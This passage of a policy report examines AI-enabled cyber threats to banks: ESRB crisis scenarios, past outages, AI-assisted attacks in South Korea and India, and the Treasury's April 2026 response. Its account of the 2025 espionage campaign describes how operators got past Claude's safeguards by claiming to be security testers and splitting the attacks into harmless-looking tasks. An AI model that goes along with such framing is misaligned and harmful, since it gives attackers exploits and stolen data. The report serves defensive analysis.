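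The public's reaction is harder to predict. Customers who cannot see their balances do not know whether their money is safe, and customers of other banks may wonder whether their bank will be next. The ESRB worries less about a single temporary outage than about repeated or simultaneous ones, which could make the whole system look fragile and lead people to move money elsewhere, even abroad. Such withdrawals would drain cash from banks already short of it. Adrian and colleagues add that an attacker could use AI to spread convincing false reports, which would do the most harm when markets are already under stress.

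The damage depends largely on how long the system is down and whether its records are still accurate. Banks can usually postpone payments for a few hours, but after several days companies may be unable to pay wages or suppliers. If an attacker has altered account balances, the bank has to establish which ones are right before it can safely reopen, and a backup may contain the same errors.

### The ESRB's hypothetical scenarios

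In an appendix to its note, the ESRB presents three scenarios in order of increasing severity. It offers them as a basis for discussion, not as forecasts, and attaches no likelihood to any of them.

In the mildest scenario, criminal groups use frontier models to steal from smaller banks, non-bank financial firms, and companies that hold cryptocurrency. Several crypto companies lose so much that they go bankrupt. Most banks lose little, and only one enters resolution, the official procedure for dealing with a failing bank. But customers of other small banks get scared and move their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies then downgrade small banks in general, which raises those banks' borrowing costs and drives away more money.

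This scenario rests on relatively modest assumptions. It does not require a failure of the payment system or an especially skilled attacker, and most of the damage to small banks comes from what customers and lenders expect to happen next. It also shows how attacks that are each too small to threaten the financial system can together put it at risk.

In the next scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves and use them for espionage, breaking into the systems of most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks notice anomalies but mostly dismiss them as noise, and the ECB and several national central banks remain convinced that nobody has broken in. Payments continue as usual. Over the following years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to anticipate European banks' plans and take business from them.

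That story does not amount to a financial crisis, but a spy who can stay inside a bank unnoticed could also prepare to disrupt it, and the system looks healthy throughout.

The most severe scenario begins when a hostile state obtains a frontier model. Intelligence agencies learn of this but wrongly expect the state to attack mainly defence companies and energy and water supplies. Instead, it breaks into payment, clearing and settlement systems and prepares a disinformation campaign to frighten the public. When it can no longer hide its use of the model and fears a leak, it attacks earlier than planned. It also passes the model to criminals and activists, who join in. Backup arrangements cannot cope with so many failures at once, and the financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

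For this to happen, the attacker has to remain undetected in well-guarded systems, the backups have to fail, and European defenders have to lack comparable models, which depends on who allows them access. The ESRB does not say how long payments stop or how much money banks cannot move, although this would largely determine whether a serious outage became a financial crisis. The scenario is useful for planning a drill, but it is little help in estimating how much disruption the system could survive.

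### Why three large outages did not become crises

Past outages are the best available evidence on how such failures spread, although none of the three usual examples involved an attack. The ESRB describes the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as the largest operational incident in history. One faulty update disabled computers at thousands of otherwise unconnected organisations, which makes it the closest real example of the shared component in the calculation above. CrowdStrike's product was meant to protect those computers, so the failure also shows how a hurried patch could go wrong.

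The other two outages hit financial market infrastructures directly. The Bank of England's payment system stopped for several hours in August 2023, and the euro area's TARGET services were down for much of a day in February 2025. The TARGET outage was especially disruptive because it affected securities settlement as well as payments, so banks had difficulty moving both cash and the bonds they might have borrowed against.

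All three disruptions were short enough for most banks to wait them out. The two payment systems resumed the same day, and CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its update, though technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Payments were late but not lost, and banks could still trust their records, which removed the worst source of doubt for customers and lenders.

Nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs, either. An attacker could choose a day when banks have unusually large payments to make, disable the backups first, or break in again as soon as the system restarts. People also had alternatives during each failure. Card payments did not depend on CHAPS being open that morning, for example, and computers without CrowdStrike's software kept running.

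Banks' finances probably helped too. The ECB judges that euro area banks are well placed to absorb shocks because they have ample liquidity and capital and good profits. Liquid assets let a bank keep meeting its obligations for a while when incoming payments stop, and capital reassures depositors that the bank can bear its losses. But neither can repair failed computer systems, and the ECB also expects that banks' funding costs could rise as liquidity in the financial system declines.

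The outages therefore support the earlier steps of the ESRB's argument, that common software can fail in many places at once and that the most important payment systems can stop. None of the outages led to the later steps, mass withdrawals and forced sales. But a few accidents that ended within a day are a poor guide to a deliberate attack lasting a week, so they do not rule those steps out.

### Attackers now, defenders later?

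The ESRB believes that frontier models will help attackers more in the short and medium term and defenders more in the long term. It expects the defensive benefits to arrive gradually over "the next few years", with a risky transition until then. But it also warns that failures across many institutions at once could permanently increase systemic cyber risk.

There is a strong case that attackers will have an early advantage, because an attacker needs only one way in and can accept many failed attempts, while a bank has to protect every system without interrupting its services. Many banks also start from a weak position. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. A deficiency does not necessarily let an attacker in, but these results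 suggest that few banks will adapt quickly.

Intruders were already moving faster before Mythos Preview appeared. Adrian and colleagues cite figures from CrowdStrike, which tracks attackers, showing that activity by groups using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. The average time an intruder took to move from the first machine to another fell by 65%, to 29 minutes. A security team that needs an hour to investigate an alarm would often be too late to stop the intruder from reaching a second machine.

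Restricting access to the best models may not delay attackers for long. According to EconoTimes, the ECB study found that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cyber security tests four months after its release, though only the most advanced models could manage the harder ones. Many of the Chinese models are also cheap and free to download. An attacker could use them to try a common technique on thousands of targets, though perhaps not to break into a well-guarded payment system.

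Counts of attacks are weaker evidence than these comparisons. The ECB study uses a database of publicly reported attacks that have a political side or involve critical infrastructure. The database's compilers widened their criteria in February 2023, so part of the later rise may come from that change. The database also leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, so it could miss an increase in the crimes that banks face most often.

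Defenders have advantages too. They can search their own source code, which attackers often cannot see, and some get new models first. *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call* (Campagne, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws that defenders had found with Mythos. AI can also spot unusual behaviour on a network and isolate machines faster than a person. Detection and isolation may matter more than patching in many cases, because most of the intrusions CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software and passed through legitimate accounts and trusted systems.

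For the long term, the ESRB's note offers little more than an analogy with earlier technological changes, which ended up favouring defenders. A better argument is that users who install a patch are permanently safe from the flaw it fixes, and any exploit an attacker has built for that flaw loses its value. If models also check new programs before release, attackers should eventually have fewer flaws to find.

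That argument depends on flaws being repaired as fast as they are found. This was not happening in autumn 2026, when Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Each new generation of models may also find flaws that the last one missed, so the supply could take a long time to run down. Old systems that nobody can patch would not benefit. Large banks might reach the safer period years before small ones, and an attacker could get to the rest through a small bank or supplier.

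The ESRB's claim about the near future is thus much better supported than its claim about the long term. In summer 2026, the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier, but the ESRB expects defenders to need years to adapt. If both estimates are right, attackers will have each new hacking ability well before most banks are ready for it.

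## Attacks on financial institutions so far

Attackers have already used AI against banks. Where investigators could identify the models, they were generally available ones, not restricted ones like Mythos Preview. The known harm is small compared with the harm in the ESRB's scenarios. It is mainly about 100,000 exposed records in South Korea and unauthorised payments in India, for which no total has been published. It is often unclear how much AI helped the attackers.

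### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, almost seven months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed someone using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

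The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run programs. The group's operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Copies of the model then scanned networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The copies mostly ran ordinary open-source security tools.

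People chose the targets and decided when to go from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and getting in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but that figure measures effort, and the whole operation depended on decisions people made during their few minutes of work.

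Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It lists large technology companies and government agencies among the organisations breached, but no bank, so there is no public evidence that the attackers got into a financial institution. The model's mistakes slowed the attackers down because people had to check its results, which included passwords that did not work and public information described as important discoveries.

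Some researchers urged caution about this account because outsiders had validated little of it, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would help other security teams look for the same group. But it could see the requests reaching its model, which sometimes arrived at several per second, too fast for a person to type. Its claim that AI did most of the work is therefore better supported than its claim about who was responsible, for which it published no evidence.

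### South Korea, autumn 2026

The best-documented attacks on banks came to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Two weeks later, the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The victims included four banks, four savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses.

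The attacker obtained names, contact details and national identity numbers. Regulators had found no evidence by then that account or card numbers had leaked. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. Some of the Shinhan customers also had their incomes and loan limits exposed.

The regulator only suspected that AI agents were involved, but CrowdStrike found more direct evidence. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes infrastructure that the company linked to the campaign. The attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese program that searches networks for weaknesses and tries to break in with little human help. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model.

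*AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) attributes the break-ins to side entrances and apparent lapses in ordinary security, which did not take remarkable hacking to exploit. When the regulator inspected 555 financial firms, it found deficiencies at 130, including missing patches, unsupported old systems and no round-the-clock monitoring. A competent human hacker could also have exploited such gaps, but would probably have taken longer to work through so many firms.

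In the previous section's calculation, many banks were compromised together because they shared a component. In South Korea, the common factor may instead have been one attacker who tried similar weaknesses at one firm after another. Regulators were still investigating whether a single group was responsible. If so, cheap automation can cause simultaneous breaches even among firms that share little software.

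The attacks also exposed a conflict between South Korea's network security rules and the use of AI for defence. Financial firms must keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, which makes it harder to use external AI services to look for flaws. Authorities had been discussing looser rules since June, and after the attacks the regulator's chairman told parliament that banks had no choice but to use AI in their defence.

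### Unauthorised payments in India

CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had caused unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and technology companies that handle payments for them or for government programmes. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes how the attackers changed business records or the settings that determine who may approve a payment, and the normal payment process then sent the money. An intruder might, for instance, replace a supplier's account number shortly before the supplier is due to be paid, and the payment system would process the instruction as valid.

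AISI's range tests stop before any money moves, but in the Indian cases, attackers equipped with AI tools broke in and stole money. CERT-In has not published which steps the tools performed and which people performed, so the cases do not show that AI carried out the thefts themselves.

The government's cybercrime centre, I4C, describes the payments as "multi-crore". A crore is ten million rupees, very roughly $100,000, so the term implies a low minimum and no maximum. The centre traced break-ins to unpatched software and badly configured servers. CERT-In also found that the tools had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. A bank that checks its payments against its records once a day might therefore not discover the theft until the money had left.

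### Thefts from payment and technology firms

Criminals have also reached financial data without attacking a bank. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal network that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. The data included millions of payment card records, which they posted on a public website to pressure the victim. In such cases, banks may have to replace the affected cards and cover fraud even though their own systems were not breached.

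A Russian-speaking criminal attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, took about 26 gigabytes from one victim, and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. In both operations the attackers used Claude models on general release. Anthropic found no hacking in this period that involved its Mythos-class models, so restricting those models more tightly would not have prevented these thefts.

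### The breach of FinCEN

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity and large cash transactions. On 24 November 2026 it disclosed that someone had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems". Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, reports that the bureau took some systems offline as a precaution but did not say which ones. The website where banks file their reports stayed up, though some of its services might be unavailable, and banks could still use a telephone hotline to get urgent information to law enforcement.

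FinCEN gave affected firms until 30 December to file, but only certain filings qualify (Lojo, 2026, *FinCEN Takes Systems Offline After Cyber Incident*). The immediate effect was therefore some delay in information that investigators use. The breach could be much more serious if the intruder read or copied the reports, because they identify customers whom banks suspect of crimes, sometimes wrongly. FinCEN has not disclosed whether that happened, how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted.

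Nobody has shown that AI played any part in the FinCEN breach, which became associated with AI mainly because of its timing. A week later, the heads of four US financial regulators assured a congressional committee that they were protecting their own systems, while the committee's senior Democrat criticised the administration over the breach. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) covered the breach and AI attacks in the same story. On the public evidence, the incident shows that a financial authority can be a victim too, but it should not be counted as an AI attack.

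### Fraud and impersonation

AI-assisted fraud is a different problem because it deceives a person or an identity check and may not involve a software flaw. CrowdStrike found that one North Korea-linked group tripled the pace of its operations, using invented recruiters and AI-generated video meetings to target financial technology firms, according to Cyber Daily. The Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's account used bots to open verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. The criminal also sent victims to fake identity-check pages that passed their details to the real service, so the victims completed a genuine check while the criminal captured the session. Patching a bank's servers would not prevent these frauds. Fraud and hacking overlap when a deceived employee gives an intruder a working login, or when criminals use stolen customer records to make a fake call from the bank more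 convincing.

### What the aggregate figures measure

Individual cases cannot show whether attacks in general are getting faster. One common measure is time to exploit, the number of days between the publication of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that uses it. Another is the zero-day rate, the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication. Adrian and colleagues chart both with data from Zerodayclock.com and find that the time to exploit has shortened markedly in recent years and that zero-days have become much more common.

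Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has exploited, so they can exaggerate recent change. Suppose three flaws become public on the same day, and attackers first exploit them after 0, 10 and 400 days. One year later, an analyst would see only the first two and calculate an average of 5 days and a zero-day rate of 50%. A year after that, all three would give an average of 137 days and a rate of 33%. If the data group flaws by year of publication, the latest years will therefore look worse than they will once later exploits are counted. Much of any change before 2026 must also have had causes other than AI, since earlier models could rarely build a working exploit.

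Other figures come from companies that see only part of the problem. *North Korea-linked hackers stole USD $2.02 billion* (Salivio, 2026) summarises findings on finance from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against intruders. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives figures for accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

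| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average time an intruder takes to reach a second machine (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | Covers intrusions that one company observed, and does not isolate the effect of AI |
| Intrusions at financial institutions with a person at the keyboard (CrowdStrike) | Up 43% in two years | Counts human-operated attacks, so it is weak evidence of automation |
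| Banned Claude accounts that used AI to build attack tools such as malware (Anthropic) | 67.3% of 832 | Includes only users whom Anthropic caught |

The 29-minute average is a weak measure of what AI has changed. CrowdStrike's customers may differ from other firms, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that attackers are fast.

### Why AI's part is hard to prove

A bank under attack cannot tell from a command whether a person or a model wrote it. Great speed suggests automation, but hackers used fast scripts long before they had AI agents. Better evidence comes from the model developer's records, as in the 2025 campaign, or from the attacker's own files, as in South Korea. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately and protects those files, investigators may have neither kind of evidence.

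Even good records can be misleading about which model an attacker used and who the attacker was. In South Korea the attacker used Claude Code, but Lee reports that some sessions ran on Grok 4.6 and on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The name of the tool therefore does not establish which developer's model was used. Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's programs use a model and charge that use to the customer's account. The developer's records would at first point to the customer whose key was stolen. Anthropic describes attackers who used one victim's key for about three weeks against other organisations.

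Identifying the person is harder still. CrowdStrike found that the attacker in South Korea had asked an AI tool to draft a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in China's Guangdong province, but had first entered a birth date that implied an age of 19. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company could not confirm the link between the attacker and the researcher. Police had traced 28 internet addresses but believed that most served to hide the attacker's tracks. The use of ARTEX does not identify the attacker either, because *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes its use in a separate spying operation. Investigators also used to treat an attacker's skill as a clue, but Anthropic now considers it unreliable because AI lets individuals run operations that once needed a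 team.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. An attacker may use a model to write a script that was already available online, or to attack fifty firms where one person could have managed five. Both count as AI-assisted attacks, but only the second greatly increases the danger. The companies and institutions that supply the evidence also have their own interests. A bank that failed to install security patches, for example, might prefer to blame an unusually advanced attacker.

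### Losses compared with warnings

In June 2026, the same month the ESRB raised its cyber risk rating to "severe", five intelligence agencies warned that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and harder to stop, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026). The South Korean and Indian attacks a few months later support the warning about speed and cost. None of the attacks described here is known to have stopped a financial market infrastructure or caused a bank to fail.

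The known losses are also small by the standards of financial cybercrime. CrowdStrike estimates that attackers linked to North Korea stole $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025. Some of these groups use AI to impersonate people, but nobody has shown how much they could have stolen without it, so the total does not measure losses caused by AI.

The public record probably understates the harm. South Korea's count of affected firms rose from seven to 16 in about a week as companies checked their systems, India has published no total, and careful spies may remain undetected. But many of the known break-ins used weaknesses that basic maintenance would have fixed, so they are not evidence that AI can break into a well-run bank.

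Most of the models identified in these attacks were probably also weaker than the two that took over AISI's hardest cyber range. If open-weight models reach that level in the first half of 2027, attackers like the one in South Korea may no longer need unpatched systems and unprotected secondary routes into a network.

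## The April 2026 Treasury meeting, and why finance ministries stepped in

On 7 April 2026, months before the South Korean and Indian attacks came to light, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury to discuss cyber risk. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview that day. Banks usually deal with supervisors and cyber security agencies on cyber risk, but this time a finance ministry took the lead. Economists have good arguments for public action on banks' security, but those arguments don't show which public body should act.

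### What happened at the meeting

Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists five chief executives who were summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Anthropic had already given the model to JPMorgan and a few other companies, so JPMorgan probably needed the warning least.

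Many of the executives were in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, the lobby group of the biggest US lenders. They were at a dinner when the call came, according to the security news site OODA Loop's summary of CNBC's reporting. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar future models and were taking precautions. None of these accounts mentions a particular flaw in banking software or an instruction the banks had to follow.

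Officials later confirmed the outline of the meeting. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on television that Bessent had brought the bankers over "along with Jay Powell" and gone through the cyber risks. A Treasury spokesperson said the purpose was to start a coordinated approach to rapid developments in AI and that more meetings would follow, PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat* reports. The Federal Reserve at first declined to comment, but on 27 April its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that Bessent and Powell had convened the largest banks to discuss Mythos.

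| Point | Who is behind it |
|---|---|
| Bessent called in bank chiefs to discuss cyber risk | The Treasury, Hassett and Bessent, on the record |
| Powell took part | Hassett and Bowman, on the record |
| Mythos was a subject of the meeting | Bowman, on the record |
| Which chief executives attended | Unnamed sources |
| Powell's presence showed that the worry was systemic risk, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic | Some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources |

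The officials differed on how urgent the meeting was. Hassett spoke of "a sense of urgency", but Bessent complained six days afterward that reports had "overdramatized" it. In an interview that Semafor's *Bessent* (2026) reproduces, he said the chief executives "happened to be in town", so it was convenient to bring them in and hear their thoughts. But he also said that both parts of risk, probability and severity, had got worse in cyber security. In May he called Mythos "a step change in the power of one large language model" and expected other companies to follow, according to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*.

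### Earlier warnings, and a ban on Anthropic's products

Bessent was concerned about payment systems before Mythos was announced. In his *Remarks Before the Economic Club of Dallas* on 20 February, he named two "significant risk frontiers" for the American economy. One was its dependence on advanced chips made in Taiwan, and the other was the possibility of a major cyber incident disrupting banks, payment systems or other financial market infrastructures.

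Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems had helped draw Bessent into AI policy. Banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money, and advanced AI models had increased that fear. This account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits what Bessent said in Dallas. It also helps explain why the Treasury and the Federal Reserve acted together. Banks can repair their own computers but not the Federal Reserve's Fedwire system, and the government also sends its payments through the Federal Reserve.

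On a call about a week before the release, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Microsoft about the security of their models and the response to cyberattacks. The heads of the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also on the call, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model before announcing it, according to a source cited in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, so the Treasury probably had at least several days to decide whom to warn.

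The Treasury's relations with Anthropic were awkward at the time. On 2 March Bessent had announced on X that the Treasury was "terminating all use of Anthropic products" (Salcedo, *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says*, 2026). President Trump had ordered the whole government to stop using them after the company refused to agree to unconditional military use of Claude (AFP, *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company only wanted to keep safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

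The ban stopped the Treasury from being Anthropic's customer, but the two could still talk. Bessent replied "Of course, of course" when asked in April whether he would work with Anthropic on the risk to banks, and he described the dispute as a specific one with the Pentagon. A spokesman told FedScoop that the Treasury's software developers had been the main users of Anthropic's products there, through Claude Code. They could have used it to check the department's own software, but the Treasury gave it up five weeks before urging banks to protect their software.

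### Why a bank may spend too little on security

A bank that suffers a breach bears only part of the harm. Other banks may not receive payments they expected, and their customers may worry about their deposits. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. The IMF working paper *Cyber Risk, Market Failures, and Financial Stability* (Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson, 2017) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why private firms may not provide enough cyber security. *Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk* (Kashyap and Wetherilt, 2019) develops it into a case for regulation.

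In an invented example, a breach would cost a bank $100 million and everyone else $300 million. The bank can lower the yearly chance of a breach by spending more on security, but each extra $2 million reduces it by less than the last. The expected cost in the table is the spending plus the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss.

| Yearly spending | Chance of a breach | Expected cost to the bank | Expected cost to everyone, including the bank |
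|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10.0 million | $40.0 million |
| $2 million | 6% | $8.0 million | $26.0 million |
| $4 million | 4.5% | $8.5 million | $22.0 million |
| $6 million | 3.5% | $9.5 million | $20.0 million |
| $8 million | 3.2% | $11.2 million | $20.8 million |

The bank does best by spending $2 million, but the total cost is lowest at $6 million. Raising its spending to $6 million would cost the bank $1.5 million a year on average and save everyone else $7.5 million. The bank has no reason to do this on its own, and the many people who would gain are too scattered to pay it to.

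More generally, let *L* be the bank's own loss, *E* the loss to others, and *p(s)* the chance of a breach when the bank spends *s*. The bank stops spending when one more dollar saves it only a dollar in expected losses, while society would want it to continue until the dollar saved everyone together only a dollar:

$$-p'(s)\,L=1 \quad\text{(bank)}, \qquad -p'(s)\,(L+E)=1 \quad\text{(society)}.$$

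The amount a bank chooses to spend falls further below what society needs as *E* grows. If frontier AI models make simultaneous breaches at several banks more likely, each breach does more damage to the rest of the system, and the shortfall widens.

Kashyap and Wetherilt give four reasons why the interests of banks and society differ. First, as in the example, a bank pays too little attention to how its failure would affect others. Second, the price of shared software does not reflect the danger created when many firms buy the same product. Third, each bank may plan to call in the same outside specialists after an attack, but those specialists could not help all the banks at once. Fourth, banks may hide what they have learned from an attack to protect their reputations, although other banks could use the information.

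Insurance could correct some of this, because an insurer that covered many banks would want to charge for the risk that they all failed together. But the market for cyber insurance is still small, as participants told the Treasury at a meeting on 27 April. The textbook remedy would be a tax on very widely used software, but Kashyap and Wetherilt see no obvious way to design one. They suggest that regulators run tests which assume that the most popular product has failed. Banks without a working alternative would have to make changes.

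### Does the argument hold?

Harm to others does not by itself prove that banks spend too little. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, calls that inference "a colossal error" and warns that naive regulation could do more harm than good. If, in the example, spending more than $2 million did not lower the chance of a breach, the bank would already be spending the right amount, even though a breach would still cost other people $300 million.

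Banks also have strong reasons to protect themselves, because a bank that patches promptly gets much of the benefit itself. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, but Kashyap and Wetherilt note that it did not affect firms that had installed the latest Windows patches.

Banks might even spend too much on preventing attacks. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* presents a model in which they do so when the risk they face is insolvency, meaning that losses use up their capital. They then put too little money into the financial reserves that would limit the damage from a successful attack. An authority that only pushed for more security spending would worsen this imbalance.

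The case for public action is therefore fairly weak for patching a bank's own machines, although slow patching suggests that self-interest is often not enough. It is much stronger for searching shared code for flaws, warning competitors about an attack, and keeping enough spare staff and equipment for a day when many banks need help.

### Why the finance ministry?

Kashyap and Wetherilt address their advice to regulators, and the externality argument does not require a finance ministry to act. Part of the Treasury's advantage is that it can get chief executives to attend a meeting. A bank's head of security may know that a system needs urgent repairs, but the chief executive can find the money and accept the risk of an outage during the work. As the call with Vance showed, the Treasury can also bring in AI developers and software makers, which bank supervisors can seldom do.

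If the government has to rescue banks or guarantee deposits, the finance ministry also has to find the money and explain the decision to the legislature. The US Treasury is unusual because a separate office prepares the federal budget, but the Treasury still borrows what the government needs, and its secretary, Bessent, answers to Congress. At a House hearing on 15 September, both Democrats and Republicans raised worries about AI with him (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*).

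The Treasury Secretary also chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators. In February Bessent argued that the council should look for weaknesses that could lead to a systemic crisis and encourage private firms to reduce them, according to Payment Expert (2026). The April meeting fits that approach because it relied on persuasion. Later in 2026 the Treasury also took on formal tasks under Executive Order 14409 and in Gold Eagle, a scheme for sharing information about software flaws.

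A warning can correct a bank's mistaken belief about its own risk. If a bank thinks the chance of a breach is 2% and learns that it is 6%, it has its own reasons to spend more on security. But a warning does not make the bank pay for the harm it causes others, so the externality remains. Athey, Gandal and Moore, in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, describe a "disconnect" between how readily people acknowledge the danger of a catastrophic cyber failure and how little firms and policymakers do about it. A meeting of chief executives could be another example if no action follows.

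### Objections to a ministry in the lead

Finance ministries employ few people who can judge what an AI model can do. The Federal Reserve's examiners know how banks operate, but that doesn't mean they know how to break into them. When Bessent met the bankers, Anthropic had published its claims about Mythos only that day, and outsiders could check few of them. A ministry may therefore end up passing on a developer's account of its own product. This risk is tolerable when the ministry is only giving a warning. A false alarm about Mythos would have led banks to make some unnecessary checks, and the British government's tests soon confirmed much of the model's ability. The risk would be more serious if the ministry were deciding which flaws to repair first or which companies could use a model.

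Anthropic suggested that an independent body could take on this work. In a passage quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), it said that a body bringing together public and private organisations might be "ideal" for large cyber security projects. Such a body could hire specialists more easily than a ministry can, but it would not answer to voters for a financial crisis and would have less power to make a reluctant bank cooperate.

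Banks have also doubted whether financial authorities can keep sensitive information safe. Banking Exchange's *Banking Groups Urge Treasury to Strengthen Cybersecurity* reports that banking groups wrote to Bessent, urging federal regulators to meet the security standards they expect of banks. Hackers had been in the systems of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury's bank supervisor, from May 2023 until they were noticed in February 2025. The breach of FinCEN in November 2026 gave banks another reason to worry. Any body that collected details of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, but the Treasury's record makes it harder to argue that the details would be safest with the Treasury.

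The guest list raised a question of fairness. Bessent and Powell summoned only banks that regulators class as systemically important, and those banks already have the largest security teams. Bowman reported that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos. Bessent told bankers in Arizona, in his *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, that community banks hold only 15% of the industry's assets and deposits but make 40% of its small-business loans.

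Whether to start with the largest banks depends on how banks affect each other's security. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* distinguishes two cases. In the first, every bank is only as safe as the least protected one, for instance when an intruder can use that bank to reach a system they all share. The authorities should then help the weakest banks. In the second, all banks benefit from the best effort by any one of them, as when one bank finds a flaw in common software and the maker repairs it for everyone. Public support should then go to the most capable banks. Both cases occur in finance, so calling the biggest banks first was reasonable in an emergency but would be a poor permanent arrangement.

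Firms already faced duplicate reporting demands before the Treasury stepped in. At its roundtable on 27 April, they asked for more consistent rules across agencies on which cyber incidents to report, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). They also wanted to be able to report incidents without being punished, so that they could tell the authorities sooner. Another ministry with its own questions could add to the burden on a security team during an attack. The Treasury can answer that it is well placed to get the agencies to agree on one set of questions, and that a general cyber security agency may not understand why a delayed payment can do more damage than a stolen file. But that defence works only if the Treasury removes some of the existing demands.

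The Treasury also wants banks to use more AI. On the day of the April meeting, it hosted a roundtable on the productivity gains from AI, where participants asked for flexible rules, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In Dallas, Bessent had called the failure to adopt productive technology a risk in itself. Promoting AI can be compatible with security, since banks need AI to find their own flaws. But the two aims conflict when a safety measure would slow adoption, and a ministry that is promoting the technology may then be too reluctant to act. A cyber security agency has less of this problem, though it may pay too little attention to the downsides of a restriction.

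### What Canada and Britain did

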